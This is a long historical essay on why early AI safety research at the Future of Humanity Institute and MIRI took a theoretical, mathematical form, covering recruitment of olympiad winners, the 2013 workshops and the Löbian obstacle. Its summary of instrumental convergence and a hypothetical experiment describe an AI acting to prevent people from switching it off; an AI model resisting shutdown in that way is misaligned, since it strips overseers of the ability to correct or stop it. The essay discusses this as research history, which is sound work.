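The Future of Humanity Institute paid salaries and was based at a university, and it had less freedom to choose its staff. According to Sandberg's (2024) insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, it employed three salaried researchers in its early years besides Bostrom, its director. Its first big project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of improving human abilities. Members had worried about AI for years, but it became a main subject of research only around 2010.

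The institute's staff working on AI risk by 2014 came from several disciplines. Bostrom was a philosopher, as was Vincent Müller, who organized much of the institute's AI conference series. Anders Sandberg had a doctorate in computational neuroscience, probably the closest any of them came to machine learning. The institute hired Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey, a former software engineer, in 2012, both as technical AI safety researchers. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, joined in 2011.

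The institute could not hire whoever Bostrom wanted. Outsiders from the faculty sat on its appointment panels, and some recruits had to do work that other academics would understand. Sandberg writes that it was nearly impossible to appoint senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty. A senior machine learning researcher would therefore have been hard to appoint even if one had applied. The obstacle was the employer's rules, which doesn't quite fit either the supply explanation or the demand explanation.

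Those rules do not account for Armstrong and Dewey. The institute managed to hire a mathematician and a software engineer for its technical posts, and both worked on theory. In 2013, Armstrong published a paper in the philosophy journal *Analysis and Metaphysics* on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. His training as a geometer does not fully explain this work.

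Contracts lasted two or three years, and the institute offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of its hires. Sandberg thinks this filtered for people who loved the work. If so, the institute, like the mailing list, kept people who enjoyed the kind of thinking already done there.

### *Superintelligence*

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that made the case for AI risk to a much wider public. The book relies on conceptual argument. It combines the orthogonality thesis with the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would find many of the same things useful, such as resources and continued existence. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to prove theorems both have a reason to acquire more computers and to prevent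 anyone from switching them off. Bostrom concluded from this that a highly intelligent system could be dangerous even if nobody intended it to be.

Bostrom's background as a philosopher may not fully explain why his book reads like philosophy. He was writing about machines that did not exist, and anyone else writing about them in 2009 would also have had to reason from general principles. Drexler, an engineer, did much the same in what he called exploratory engineering, which applies known physics and standard engineering to technology that nobody has built, in order to establish the minimum that such technology could do.

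The institute's work on subjects that could be observed is more revealing. In 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom surveyed experts about when machines might reach human-level intelligence, because they could measure expert opinion. A programme on future technology that began the same year brought in Michael Osborne, an Oxford engineer who works on machine learning. He and the economist Carl Frey developed a way to estimate which jobs computers could take over, which produced the much-quoted figure of 47 per cent. So a machine learning researcher was already working on one of the institute's projects, but he studied jobs, for which data existed, rather than superintelligence. The choice of method seems to have depended on the subject at least as much as on anyone's discipline.

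But simpler machines existed, including the circuit that became a radio, so the question isn't quite settled. An author trained in machine learning might have built a book around such cases and tried to produce more of them. Bostrom had also said in 2006 that the institute would "focus on those questions that are amenable to analysis". Which questions are amenable depends partly on who analyses them. The weak supply explanation therefore applies here, as it did to MIRI's criteria for choosing problems.

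### Owain Evans

In May 2012, Owain Evans took part in a seminar at the institute with Bostrom, Drexler and the physicist David Deutsch on how to analyse the limits of technological progress, a highly theoretical topic. Evans trained in philosophy, so if the strong supply explanation were right, he should have gone on writing philosophy about AI.

He became an experimenter instead. He co-wrote a survey, published in 2018, that asked AI researchers when machines would outperform people. Later he led experiments on language models, the systems behind chatbots, including a test of whether they repeat falsehoods that many people believe. He became interested in AI risk before he acquired his machine learning expertise, so that expertise can't explain his interest.

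The arrival of systems worth testing better explains Evans's change of direction, but everyone else had access to the same systems. Slepnev, who had a background in software, still preferred the mathematics in 2026. Bostrom, a philosopher like Evans who worked at the same place for some years, published another book of philosophy in 2024, *Deep Utopia*, about what people would live for if technology had solved all their problems.

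## The search for competition mathematicians, 2012

In 2012 the Singularity Institute published its plans for finding researchers, which listed mathematical ability first. The supply and demand explanations differ on when this should have happened. An institute with many mathematicians might easily conclude that its problem was mathematical, but the Singularity Institute had almost none at the time, so its leaders probably got the idea elsewhere. For almost a decade, Yudkowsky had been describing the colleagues he wanted, and at first he asked for programmers.

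### From hackers to olympiad winners

Yudkowsky's earliest known description of the people he wanted to recruit is a web page called "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". A seed AI is one that can improve its own design. The blogger Jeff Kaufman, who quotes the page in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017), dates it to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. Yudkowsky wanted "the best True Hackers we can find". The main requirement was "programming ability, experience, and sustained reliable output", though some knowledge of cognitive science would help. The team would probably work in Java. He warned that there might be few places for "nongeniuses".

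These requirements suited his plan at the time to build an AI. He had already tried to develop a programming language, Flare, to write it in. He was "tempted to say that a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", although he would not permanently disqualify anyone for having one.

The page may have lost the institute some goodwill among machine learning researchers, whom it later lacked. When Kaufman talked to researchers in the field in 2017, one brought up the page as obviously the work of a crank and had a very low opinion of everything connected with Yudkowsky. Kaufman asked Yudkowsky whether he still stood by it. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and compared it to an old scientific paper that its author would now write differently but would not retract.

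By 2009 or 2010 he was looking for other people. A critic on LessWrong asked why an institute that hoped to build Friendly AI recruited from a forum of amateurs instead of from Google, Intel, IBM or DARPA, the American military's research agency. Yudkowsky replied that those places were "not nearly high-end enough". He wanted winners from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where school students from around the world attempt six hard problems over two days. He also wanted winners from the programming olympiads, other young stars, and older ones with experience. Nobody had the professional skills he needed, he explained, so he looked for proof of talent and of the ability to learn fast. (The discussion has to be dated from its contents. Yudkowsky mentioned that he had worked on something related to timeless decision theory that summer and was busy with his book on rationality.)

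Yudkowsky wanted olympiad winners because he saw a medal as a sign of ability, and a programming medal would do as well. He did not say that the work required mathematics. But his idea of the work had changed since 2003. He told the same critic that writing code was easy and that the hard part was knowing which code to write, which nobody yet knew. The institute therefore needed people who could work that out, and he saw no point in programming before they had.

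He held only the core team to this standard. The institute's December 2009 *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* was also open to people who could improve the LessWrong wiki, make good videos about AI risk, or write papers on subjects such as the economics of AI software.

A doctoral student in the discussion suggested giving a guest lecture at the training camps that countries run for their olympiad teams. Someone speaking for the institute, who was already thinking about how to reach olympiad contestants, replied that a recommendation from a former camp member would help, but that the institute knew former members only from the American mathematics and computing camps.

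### The case for new mathematics

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, gave a different reason for recruiting mathematicians in *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, published in the first week of June 2012 as part of a series about what donors' money could buy. He wrote that Friendly AI and better decision theories would require researchers to "invent new math", and that this was why the institute had aimed its recruiting at talent in mathematics and computer science.

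This is the clearest statement of the demand explanation by anyone in charge at the time. But Muehlhauser was explaining an existing policy to donors, and Yudkowsky had earlier defended much the same policy on the ground that talent was what counted. The need for new mathematics was plausible, since Löb's theorem was an obstacle to building an AI that could trust its successors and nobody knew how to get around it. That need may have been part of the thinking all along, but in the surviving statements the preference for olympiad winners appears a couple of years before this argument for it.

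Muehlhauser wanted young people in particular because he thought they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers and competition for status, and were better at inventing mathematics, since mental abilities decline with age. Only the last reason concerns mathematics. All three favor people who are less likely to have machine learning expertise, which takes years of graduate study or paid research to acquire and is usually found in people with established careers.

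Readers disputed the claim about age. One asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, then 60, and was told that it was not closed to older people. Another cited a 1988 review of research on age and achievement. It found that mathematicians are most productive in their late twenties or early thirties and that their output later falls to less than a quarter of its peak rate, although the average quality of their contributions stays about the same. The same reader then recalled once citing other studies in which middle-aged scientists were the most productive, and decided to reread them all.

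To reach young people, Muehlhauser planned to print the first chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel cheaply in Taiwan and hand them out in mathematics and computer science departments, where the novel was popular. He also planned to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays. With more money, the institute would attend the International Mathematical Olympiad and a programming contest for high school students. It would also build a network of mathematically able people who worried about AI, so that an interested student always had someone to talk to next.

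He also wanted to write a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI*, so that people who did not think AI risk was important would at least see some "sexy, interesting problems" they could work on. These people would come for the mathematics, which was also what had drawn Slepnev to decision theory. Someone who joins for the problems has no reason to move to experiments when the evidence about AI changes, so recruiting this way could keep a field theoretical.

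### Six criteria and five steps

On 6 June 2012 Muehlhauser followed this with *Building toward a Friendly AI team*. He did not think it obvious that the institute should build a Friendly AI itself, but he argued that preparing to do so would be worthwhile because it would improve the organization and bring very able people into the cause. He called these people "superhero mathematicians" and listed the qualities they would need.

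| Criterion | Muehlhauser's reason |
|---|---|
| Highly intelligent and especially good at mathematics, "probably at the IMO medal-winning level" | The team would have to create a lot of new mathematics |
| Trustworthy | Most of the work would be on AI designs, which could become more dangerous if they reached people less concerned with safety |
| Altruistic | The fate of humanity might be in the team's hands |
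| Hard-working and determined | The problem is very difficult |
| Deeply committed to reducing AI risk | Hedge funds or Google might otherwise hire people away, along with what they knew |
| Unusually rational | Rationality would help the team avoid philosophical confusions and work well together |

Muehlhauser gave the second criterion because he expected most of the team's work to be on the architecture of an AI, with less on the theory of friendliness. Experience with existing AI systems would seem useful for work on architecture, but it isn't one of the six criteria. He said there were other criteria, but called these some of the biggest.

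Muehlhauser thought that almost nobody alive might meet all six, so the institute would have to produce such people. His plan had five steps:

1. Find people with enough mathematical ability.
2. Train them on AI risk and rationality.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined of those.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

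Muehlhauser put mathematical ability first because he thought it was harder to change than the other qualities. An institute can try to persuade a brilliant mathematician that AI is dangerous, but it can do little to turn someone worried about AI into a brilliant mathematician. LessWrong had instead attracted people who were interested in the subject, whatever their abilities.

The order of the tests matters because Muehlhauser planned to offer the training only to those who had passed the first one. A doctoral student in machine learning who had never excelled at mathematics would not get the training that might have led to a place on the team. The fifth criterion would also rule out many people with established careers, because employers like Google hired machine learning researchers.

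Some commenters thought the worry about departures was misplaced, because a researcher who left for Google could warn the institute about what was happening there and explain the institute's concerns to Google. Another commenter invented a conversation in which a donor asks who is working on the secret AI project, learns that the institute decided to train high schoolers "since we couldn't find any researchers we could trust", and backs slowly away.

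### Do contests find the right people?

One reader of *Building toward a Friendly AI team* asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" The reader had won a medal at an international science olympiad after handing in the first round unfinished, and had not found the questions very hard. Two teammates had gone into medicine, by their own account for the money. The reader argued that selecting for medals overlooks able people who never entered or who put off the work, and that medals don't guarantee altruism or concern about AI.

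Others said contests also reward privilege. One commenter knew two IMO medallists from university, both of whom had gone through an early tutoring programme and had a mathematics professor for a parent. Another replied that many top scorers trained alone or with friends, and that websites had made this easier.

A more damaging objection was that contests test the wrong skill. Contest problems are short and designed to have a solution, whereas in research nobody may know whether a problem can be solved or even how to state it. The doctoral student in the earlier discussion had met many stars at the programming olympiad, but found that skill at such problems did not necessarily help in judging which direction in AI research would be productive. A commenter in 2012 quoted a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, who compared contests to spelling bees. Good spelling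 has some connection with good writing, but a champion speller may not have the talent to become a writer.

Someone from the institute asked whether anyone knew a better predictor of raw mathematical ability than contests and early SAT scores. A critic answered, "Past achievement in original math research, of course." A defender of contests replied that young people rarely have any. Student research projects are mostly poor, the defender argued, and when one is good, it is hard to tell how much the adviser contributed, while contests are at least open to many students and use the same standard for all of them. A critic pointed out that teenagers would need another five to ten years of study before they could do basic research. Someone replied, "Yes. So?" and said the institute could meanwhile get them interested in rationality and in threats to humanity's survival.

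The best defence of contests came from one of the people who had used them to select students, apparently Paul Christiano, an IMO silver medallist. He agreed that most people of medal-winning ability have no medal and that some medallists lack that ability. But he thought that, until people begin research careers, contests produced "fewer false positives by far than almost any other external indicators".

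Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a country's 100,000 students of a certain age could do the research, and that 15 of them are among the 20 students who win medals in a contest. A medallist then has a 75% chance of being able to do the research, compared with 0.1% for a student picked at random. The other 85 capable students win no medals. Missing them hardly matters to an institute that needs ten people, but it matters more to the character of the field, because they may be a different sort of person, and some will have spent their school years building things instead of practising for contests.

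### Philosophers and inventors

Other critics thought the institute was recruiting from the wrong profession. One understood the plan as surrounding a single philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, with mathematicians, and asked who would catch his philosophical mistakes. This commenter thought that being unable to find a second such thinker would be reason enough not to build the team. Another critic said that people at the institute came close to equating elite mathematical ability with philosophical ability. This critic thought more mathematics would improve a talented philosopher but would only turn other people into mathematicians and scientists.

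This objection accepted that the work was theoretical, but another critic did not. The critic argued that inventors build new technology and that formal mathematics mostly distracts them, citing the Wright brothers, who needed little mathematics and whose most powerful tool was the wind tunnel. In the critic's view, the institute should therefore look for the people who were going to build general AI anyway, and "they will almost certainly not be mathematicians". The critic added that mainstream AI was turning to practical methods loosely inspired by the brain, and that Friendly AI as a branch of mathematics might end up like string theory, with no application.

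Defenders replied that Alan Turing and John von Neumann had helped invent the computer. The critic answered that engineers had built the first ones, and that one of them, Konrad Zuse in Germany, had probably never heard of Turing. Another defender pointed to modern cryptography, which grew out of pure mathematics, and argued that a team without mathematicians might miss the one result it needed.

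The point about practical methods seems stronger now than it did in June 2012, when deep learning was just beginning to advance quickly. But the wind tunnel is a weaker analogy for safety than for invention. The Wrights could test a wing in one because a bad wing did no harm there, but the institute's leaders doubted that anyone could test a superintelligence as safely. That doubt had nothing to do with who was available, and the choice between looking for mathematicians and looking for inventors depended on it.

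### SPARC

The institute's most direct approach to young mathematicians was SPARC, a free summer programme for high school students. It first ran from 6 to 13 August 2012 and cost roughly $30,000 to run. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, both former olympiad contestants, organized it with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which the institute was then spinning off. The organizers relied heavily on contest results to choose students, and invited many of the students they wanted to apply by writing to them.

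Muehlhauser told donors in *Reaching young math/compsci talent* that SPARC would have no classes on threats to humanity's survival, but that it would draw young talent towards "efficient altruism in general". The aims that the organizers carried over to 2013 were consistent with this. They included teaching students to notice common biases, to work with other people, and to use mathematical tools, including basic machine learning methods, in large decisions such as judging a charity or a public policy. Muehlhauser's five steps did not include machine learning.

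SPARC was at least partly a recruiting effort. A reader asked whether it could do more good than established mathematics camps, which had experienced teachers and far more money. The institute replied that those camps taught other things, "and they don't put these young students into contact with us".

SPARC's students came too late to explain why early AI safety research was theoretical. A 17-year-old who attended in 2012 would normally have finished a first degree in about 2017, when the institute's theoretical agenda was several years old. The organizers' careers are better evidence. Christiano was a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, and Steinhardt was doing a doctorate in AI at Stanford. Both had succeeded in mathematics contests, but they later worked on the safety of machine learning systems and not only on theory.

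### What the competitors wanted

In a third post, written before the institute changed its name in early 2013, Luke Muehlhauser asked top competitors and successful mathematicians to contact him about the institute's strategy. His examples included people with a top score at the IMO or in the Putnam, a notoriously hard contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. One reader wondered how the world's best differential topologist could help with strategy. The explanation was that the institute wanted to know what it would take to recruit young competitors.

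The competitors most often wanted to see technical results that the Singularity Institute had already produced, and one or two colleagues they would find impressive. Most respondents wanted evidence that the problems were solvable and that the institute in particular could solve them, and did not care about peer review. The institute treated the answers with some caution because people are often wrong about their own motives, and it was also collecting other kinds of data.

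A commenter had made much the same point to Yudkowsky in the discussion of 2009 or 2010. Yudkowsky had said that finishing the rationality book mattered more to him than writing up his decision theory with "impressive Greek symbols". The commenter thought good technical papers would do more to attract the one-in-a-million people he wanted.

If the competitors were right about themselves, the institute had to produce some mathematics before it could hire the mathematicians. That gave it a reason to work on problems that would impress them, in addition to any belief about what would make AI safe. The mathematicians' skills could therefore have influenced the agenda before they joined. The order of hiring cannot rule out this form of the supply explanation.

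### Talent or mathematics

The order of events still favors the demand explanation. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser called for exceptional mathematicians when the institute had hardly any, and neither was recruiting people like himself. One commenter on *Building toward a Friendly AI team* complained that the institute's core members had no interesting accomplishments in mathematics, and saw the talk of elite mathematics as showing off. If the complaint was fair, it counts against the strong supply explanation, because leaders without mathematical training had decided that the work required it.

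But part of what they wanted had nothing to do with the agenda. Yudkowsky was already looking for geniuses in 2003, when the job was programming in Java. The person who was apparently Christiano defended success in contests as an early sign of "general intelligence". Most of the employers who approached one programming medallist were in quantitative finance and technology start-ups, and they presumably didn't want proofs about idealized agents. An organization that believes a few extremely able people matter more than anyone's training can end up hiring many olympiad medallists, whatever its work is.

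The origin of the institute's taste for olympiads is less clear. Another commenter suspected that it came from knowing Christiano, who was then an unpaid research associate. "No, we were IMO fetishists before we met Paul," someone from the institute replied. Yudkowsky's earlier comment makes this believable. Working with Marcello Herreshoff, the competition-trained student who was much quicker at proofs than he was, may also have persuaded Yudkowsky to look for more people like him. The medallist who was apparently Christiano suggested that the institute also liked a measure that "reflects well on the current state of affairs". That is, it may have described its ideal researcher partly by a credential that its friends already had.

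None of this explains why the institute would have set its recruits to work on theory. People with that much general ability could have learned machine learning, as Steinhardt was doing, and an institute that wanted experiments could have made it part of their training. Muehlhauser's second step covered only AI risk and rationality, so a medallist could have completed all five steps and joined the team without ever training a model.

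## MIRI's research workshops of 2013

In early 2013 MIRI turned from public outreach to mathematical research. Most of its work since about 2006 had been outreach, including an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Singularity University acquired the conference, and CFAR took over MIRI's rationality training. This left MIRI with research, but it had hardly any researchers. Even at the end of the year, Yudkowsky was the only one among its five full-time staff.

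MIRI's leaders therefore committed to mathematics before they had hired mathematicians, as the demand explanation predicts. But they chose mathematics partly because they could find people to do it, which is closer to the supply explanation.

### Why mathematics

MIRI's leaders spent January to March planning and consulted more than 20 outside advisers. In April MIRI (2013) published its strategy for the year. MIRI saw less need for its own outreach, because institutes at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to warn the public about AI and had the prestige of their universities.

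MIRI then had to decide what to research. It did not want to write many more introductions to AI risk, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was forthcoming. Research on strategy, such as how AI might develop and what could be done about it, was valuable but "difficult to purchase", because very few people knew enough to contribute. MIRI had the same difficulty with the philosophical side of Friendly AI, where nobody could yet state the problems precisely.

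It was easier to recruit people for mathematical work, because any mathematician with the right background could quickly understand a precisely stated problem and might work on it "whether or not they think it's a socially important problem". Academics also noticed mathematical work sooner. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told supporters that this was exciting and that the move to research had been the goal for roughly a decade.

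MIRI's leaders preferred mathematics to strategy and philosophy in part because more people could do it, whether or not it would do more for safety. They also thought that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop the technical theory, and they hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones, as happened when Claude Shannon found a way to measure information. They did not compare these options with experiments in machine learning. The shortage of philosophers and strategists can't explain that omission, though it helps to explain why they preferred mathematics.

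On LessWrong, a contributor objected that people who came for the puzzles might move on to problems that made AI more capable, and that MIRI would be unable to stop them. Muehlhauser replied that MIRI would learn from the mathematics how hard Friendly AI was and what kinds of researchers it needed, and that the work would also bring prestige and recruits.

### Workshops as job trials

MIRI modeled the workshops on a one-week meeting of four people in November 2012, which had achieved more than it expected. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a consistent logical system able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. The four participants found that a system could come very close to doing so if it gave its sentences probabilities instead of marking each one true or false.

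MIRI held five workshops in 2013 to introduce more researchers to its research problems and make progress on them. The workshops were also a cheap way to see how people worked before offering anyone a salary, since MIRI estimated that further ones would cost about $5,000 each.

| Workshop | Length | Participants | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, Berkeley | 3 weeks | 12 | As many open problems as possible |
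| July, Berkeley | 1 week | 8 | Agents that reason about themselves; uncertainty about mathematical statements |
| September, Berkeley | 1 week | 11 | Decision theory |
| November, Oxford | 1 week | 11 | The same subjects as in July |
| December, Berkeley | 1 week | 13 | The same subjects as in July |

MIRI held the April workshop to find out which problems people could make progress on and who was likely to be useful later. Only five of the twelve participants stayed for all three weeks. The group improved existing work on programs that cooperate by reading each other's code, and that work became the paper by Barasz and colleagues.

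MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists many familiar names among the participants. Dai, Drescher and Slepnev, from the decision theory mailing list, attended the September workshop. Armstrong and Dewey attended the November workshop, which the Future of Humanity Institute hosted. John Baez, who had told readers that whatever he did next should involve mathematics, attended in December.

The workshops worked as job trials, although they led to few hires. MIRI expected to hire two of the year's 35 participants in the first half of 2014, one of them Nate Soares, then a software engineer at Google. Benja Fallenstein of Bristol University, who attended at least three of the workshops, had also joined the staff by 2015.

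### Who came

MIRI's review of the year gives some figures on participants and on people who applied to future workshops after an application form went online in June.

| Group | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with a doctorate | 15 of 35 | 43% |
| Doctorates in mathematics | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Doctorates in computer science | 4 of 15 | 27% |
| Doctorates in cognitive science | 1 of 15 | 7% |
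| Joint doctorates in philosophy and computer science | 1 of 15 | 7% |
| Participants in faculty posts (assistant professor or above) | 3 of 35 | 9% |
| Serious applicants whom MIRI judged promising | 60 of 227 | 26% |
| Promising applicants who attended in 2013 | 23 of 60 | 38% |

MIRI had assessed 180 of the applications and judged a third of those promising. It had not finished assessing another 47. About half of the 23 attendees had little or no previous contact with MIRI, so the workshops drew people from outside its existing network.

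Almost all the participants were under 30 and had published little. In 2012 Muehlhauser had set out to recruit young people. After a year of workshops, he wanted more experienced people, who would know more of the existing results and how to write up their own.

The figures do not show how many participants had machine learning expertise. A doctorate in computer science may or may not be in machine learning, and the review does not give the fields of the 20 participants without doctorates. At least one participant, Bas Steunebrink, came from an AI laboratory. He worked at IDSIA, a Swiss institute known for neural networks, but he had published on programs that rewrite themselves, which was close to the subject of the workshop he attended.

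The figures also do not show whom MIRI turned away. The review does not give the applicants' fields, and its count of 227 leaves out people who were "clearly incapable of math research". Mathematical ability had therefore already helped decide who counted as a serious applicant, which was reasonable for a mathematics workshop. Machine learning researchers who saw that the workshops were about logic may not have applied.

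Of the 13 participants with a doctorate in mathematics or computer science, nine were mathematicians, which is weak evidence that MIRI favored mathematicians over computer scientists. In the 2012 survey of LessWrong readers, mathematicians outnumbered academic computer scientists by about three to two, so a random selection of 13 people from those two groups would include about eight mathematicians on average. The comparison is rough, because the survey included students and not every participant read LessWrong.

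At least five of the 35 participants worked at Google, and they spent the workshops on logic and decision theory. Two people at the Oxford workshop, Jan Leike and Jacob Hilton, went on to do machine learning research at OpenAI. Participants' skills at the time did not determine what they could do later, and for many of them, those skills did not fully determine what they worked on that week.

### The Löbian obstacle

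Three of the five workshops dealt mainly with agents that reason about themselves. The best-known problem in that area was the Löbian obstacle, which concerns an agent that builds a successor, possibly an improved version of itself. Yudkowsky brought a draft paper on the problem to the April workshop and published a revised version with Marcello Herreshoff in June.

Suppose an agent, the parent, is guarding a diamond. It acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, meaning that the diamond will survive. All its proofs use one set of axioms and inference rules, called T. The parent could build a successor that thinks faster but also acts only when it has a safety proof in T. Switching on the successor is itself an action, so the parent first needs a proof that everything the successor does will be safe.

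This ought to be easy, since the parent can read the successor's code. The trouble comes from Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "T contains a proof of P". For any T that can express ordinary arithmetic, the theorem is:

If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if T contains a proof of P, then P is true. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes this for every P, but T can prove it only when it can already prove P. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano et al., 2022) explains that a proof system cannot trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

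The proof uses Kurt Gödel's method for writing sentences that refer to themselves. Let L be the sentence "if T contains a proof of this sentence, then P". In symbols, L is equivalent to □L → P.

1. Assume that T proves □P → P.
2. Suppose T contains a proof of L. Then it also contains a proof of □L → P, because that is what L means. It contains a proof of □L as well, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation that T can describe. Together these give a proof of P. T can carry out this whole argument, so T proves □L → □P.
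3. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
5. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. With step 3, this gives a proof of P.

Now return to the parent and its successor.

1. By reading the successor's code, the parent can prove that if the successor takes an action, then T contains a proof that the action is safe.
2. The parent needs to prove something slightly different, which is that if the successor takes an action, then the action is safe.
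3. To get from one to the other, it could use the principle that if T contains a proof that an action is safe, then the action is safe. It would need this for every action open to the successor, because it can't predict which ones a faster thinker will choose.
4. This principle has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, T can prove it for an action only if T can prove that the action is safe.
5. One possible action is to throw the diamond into a furnace. If T is reliable, it can't prove that this is safe. It therefore can't prove the principle for the furnace either, and the parent cannot approve the successor.

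If T is reliable, it contains no proof that using the furnace is safe, so the successor will never use it. But the parent can't prove this. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a proof that T cannot prove the furnace safe would also prove that T is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

The parent could check the successor's proof before each action. But then the successor could do nothing without the parent's approval, so there would be little point in making it faster.

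An agent that acts only on proofs cannot trust arithmetic without proving that it is reliable, as a human mathematician can. Its designers could give it a stronger system, made up of a formal system T and an axiom that whatever T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that used T, but that successor could not approve another that used T. With a hundred layers of such axioms, a hundred generations could follow, each using a weaker system than the one before.

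Fallenstein found a partial solution to this problem. The new system contains a whole number *k* whose value the agent never learns. As long as *k* is above zero, the agent may accept what its successor proves, with *k* reduced by one. Every generation can then use the same system, and the designers can assume *k* is as large as they like. But nobody could say what *k* would mean to a real agent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had another solution, in which the agent comes to believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Both solutions worked technically, but nobody would have wanted to build either into an AI.

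### What the problem required

Contributors needed to know how a formal system can describe its own proofs, what Gödel's theorems rule out, and how to show that a new set of axioms is consistent. Logicians learn this in graduate school, but most other mathematicians never study it in any depth. Knowledge of machine learning would not have helped, because the problem involves no data or training, and no experiment could overturn Löb's theorem. A trained neural network does not choose actions by finding proofs, so researchers working with one would not run into the obstacle.

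In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard granted that agents based on proof offered some hope of guaranteed good behaviour, but objected that AI had recently succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning.

The argument for proofs depends on how many times an AI might rewrite itself. Suppose, for illustration, that testing can reduce the risk of a disastrous mistake to one in a million per rewrite. After a million rewrites, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63 per cent. If the mistakes change what the AI is trying to do, it may have no reason to correct them. One contributor to the discussions on LessWrong said that formal proof was the only way they knew to reach the necessary confidence. The accumulated risk is a reason to want some kind of guarantee about self-modification, regardless of who is available to work on it, but it does not show that the agent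 must act only on proofs in T.

### "Crisp enough"

Yudkowsky said MIRI cared about the Löbian obstacle because it was "a problem crisp enough that other people can work on"; he did not think it was necessarily important in itself. He was correcting Jacob Steinhardt, who had assumed that MIRI cared about it because any safe AI would have to overcome it. Steinhardt was one of three critics who met MIRI's leaders in October 2013, and Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is the transcript of that meeting.

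He thought it entirely possible that the eventual theory of AI would avoid the obstacle, or that it had a simple solution nobody had thought of. He valued it as a way to start work on how an agent should reason about itself. He found it extremely difficult to separate out any part of Friendly AI that other people could work on, so he considered such a part "extremely valuable". Later in the meeting he said he had no other problem as crisp. Steinhardt had heard him say several times that the obstacle was not big, and had always taken this to mean that it was small.

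This is the best evidence that the available workers shaped the choice of problems, because the person who set the agenda said so at the time, and in doing so admitted that MIRI's most prominent problem might not matter. It also fits MIRI's April 2013 strategy, which favored mathematics partly because outsiders could pick it up. In both cases MIRI was thinking about people it hoped to attract, since it had almost no researchers of its own.

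But the wider interest in agents that modify themselves predated the workshops. Yudkowsky worked on it from 2003 to 2009, including the summer of 2006 with Peter de Blanc and Nick Hay. According to MIRI, this work produced early versions of many of the problems it published in 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were already working on the Löbian obstacle in the summer of 2009, before there were any workshops, so they did not choose it for them. In October 2013, Yudkowsky was more confident that self-modification mattered than that the Löbian obstacle did.

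So the demand explanation better accounts for the subject, while the supply explanation, in its weak form, accounts for the choice of which part of it to present publicly. The two overlap somewhat, because in 2009 Yudkowsky was working with a competition mathematician, whose abilities may already have influenced what they tried.

"Crisp" also had a narrow meaning, since Yudkowsky was looking for something that mathematicians could prove. An experimenter might call it a crisp problem to train a simulated agent and see whether it learns to stop people from switching it off. The supply of mathematicians explains why Yudkowsky wanted a precise mathematical problem rather than a vague philosophical one, but not why he preferred proof to experiment. One explanation for that preference is his belief that testing would not make a superintelligence safe.

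### Did outsiders take it up?

The mathematician Nik Weaver was one of seven people who visited only for the first day of a workshop. In December 2013 he published *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, which deals with the problem of agents that must trust each other's proofs. He suggested that a machine might avoid part of the difficulty if its designers restricted which parts of its code it could rewrite.

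Overall, though, MIRI got less independent work out of the workshops than Muehlhauser had hoped. He concluded that a mathematician could enjoy the Löbian obstacle without caring about AI, but that most of the useful progress came from people who thought about AI while they worked. Someone writing for a mathematics journal could spend all day on questions very close to MIRI's and produce nothing it could use. Although MIRI's problems were more precise than philosophy, the strongest researchers he talked to often complained that they were not formal or clear enough.

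Yudkowsky's doubts about the obstacle were reasonable. Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs, though he did not show that such agents would build successors like themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some basic results of that kind for agents that maximize expected utility. Others have continued to work with logic, and *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two systems that avoid the obstacle and argues that many standard models of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent reasons about itself.

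Abram Demski attended MIRI's July 2013 workshop. He was still working on the same family of problems twelve years later, when anyone could run experiments on powerful AI systems. A lack of systems to experiment on therefore can't be the main reason he chose theory.

### The reading list

By January 2013 the institute had published *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers*, a list of subjects for people who wanted to do this work. In it, Louie Helm, the institute's deputy director, wrote that he had once assumed Friendly AI was mostly a programming problem but had learned that it was "mostly a math problem". He recommended 22 courses, seven of them in logic and related subjects (set theory, mathematical logic, computability, incompleteness, metamathematics, model theory and category theory). Others covered probability, algorithms, program verification, quantum computing and the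 psychology of human error.

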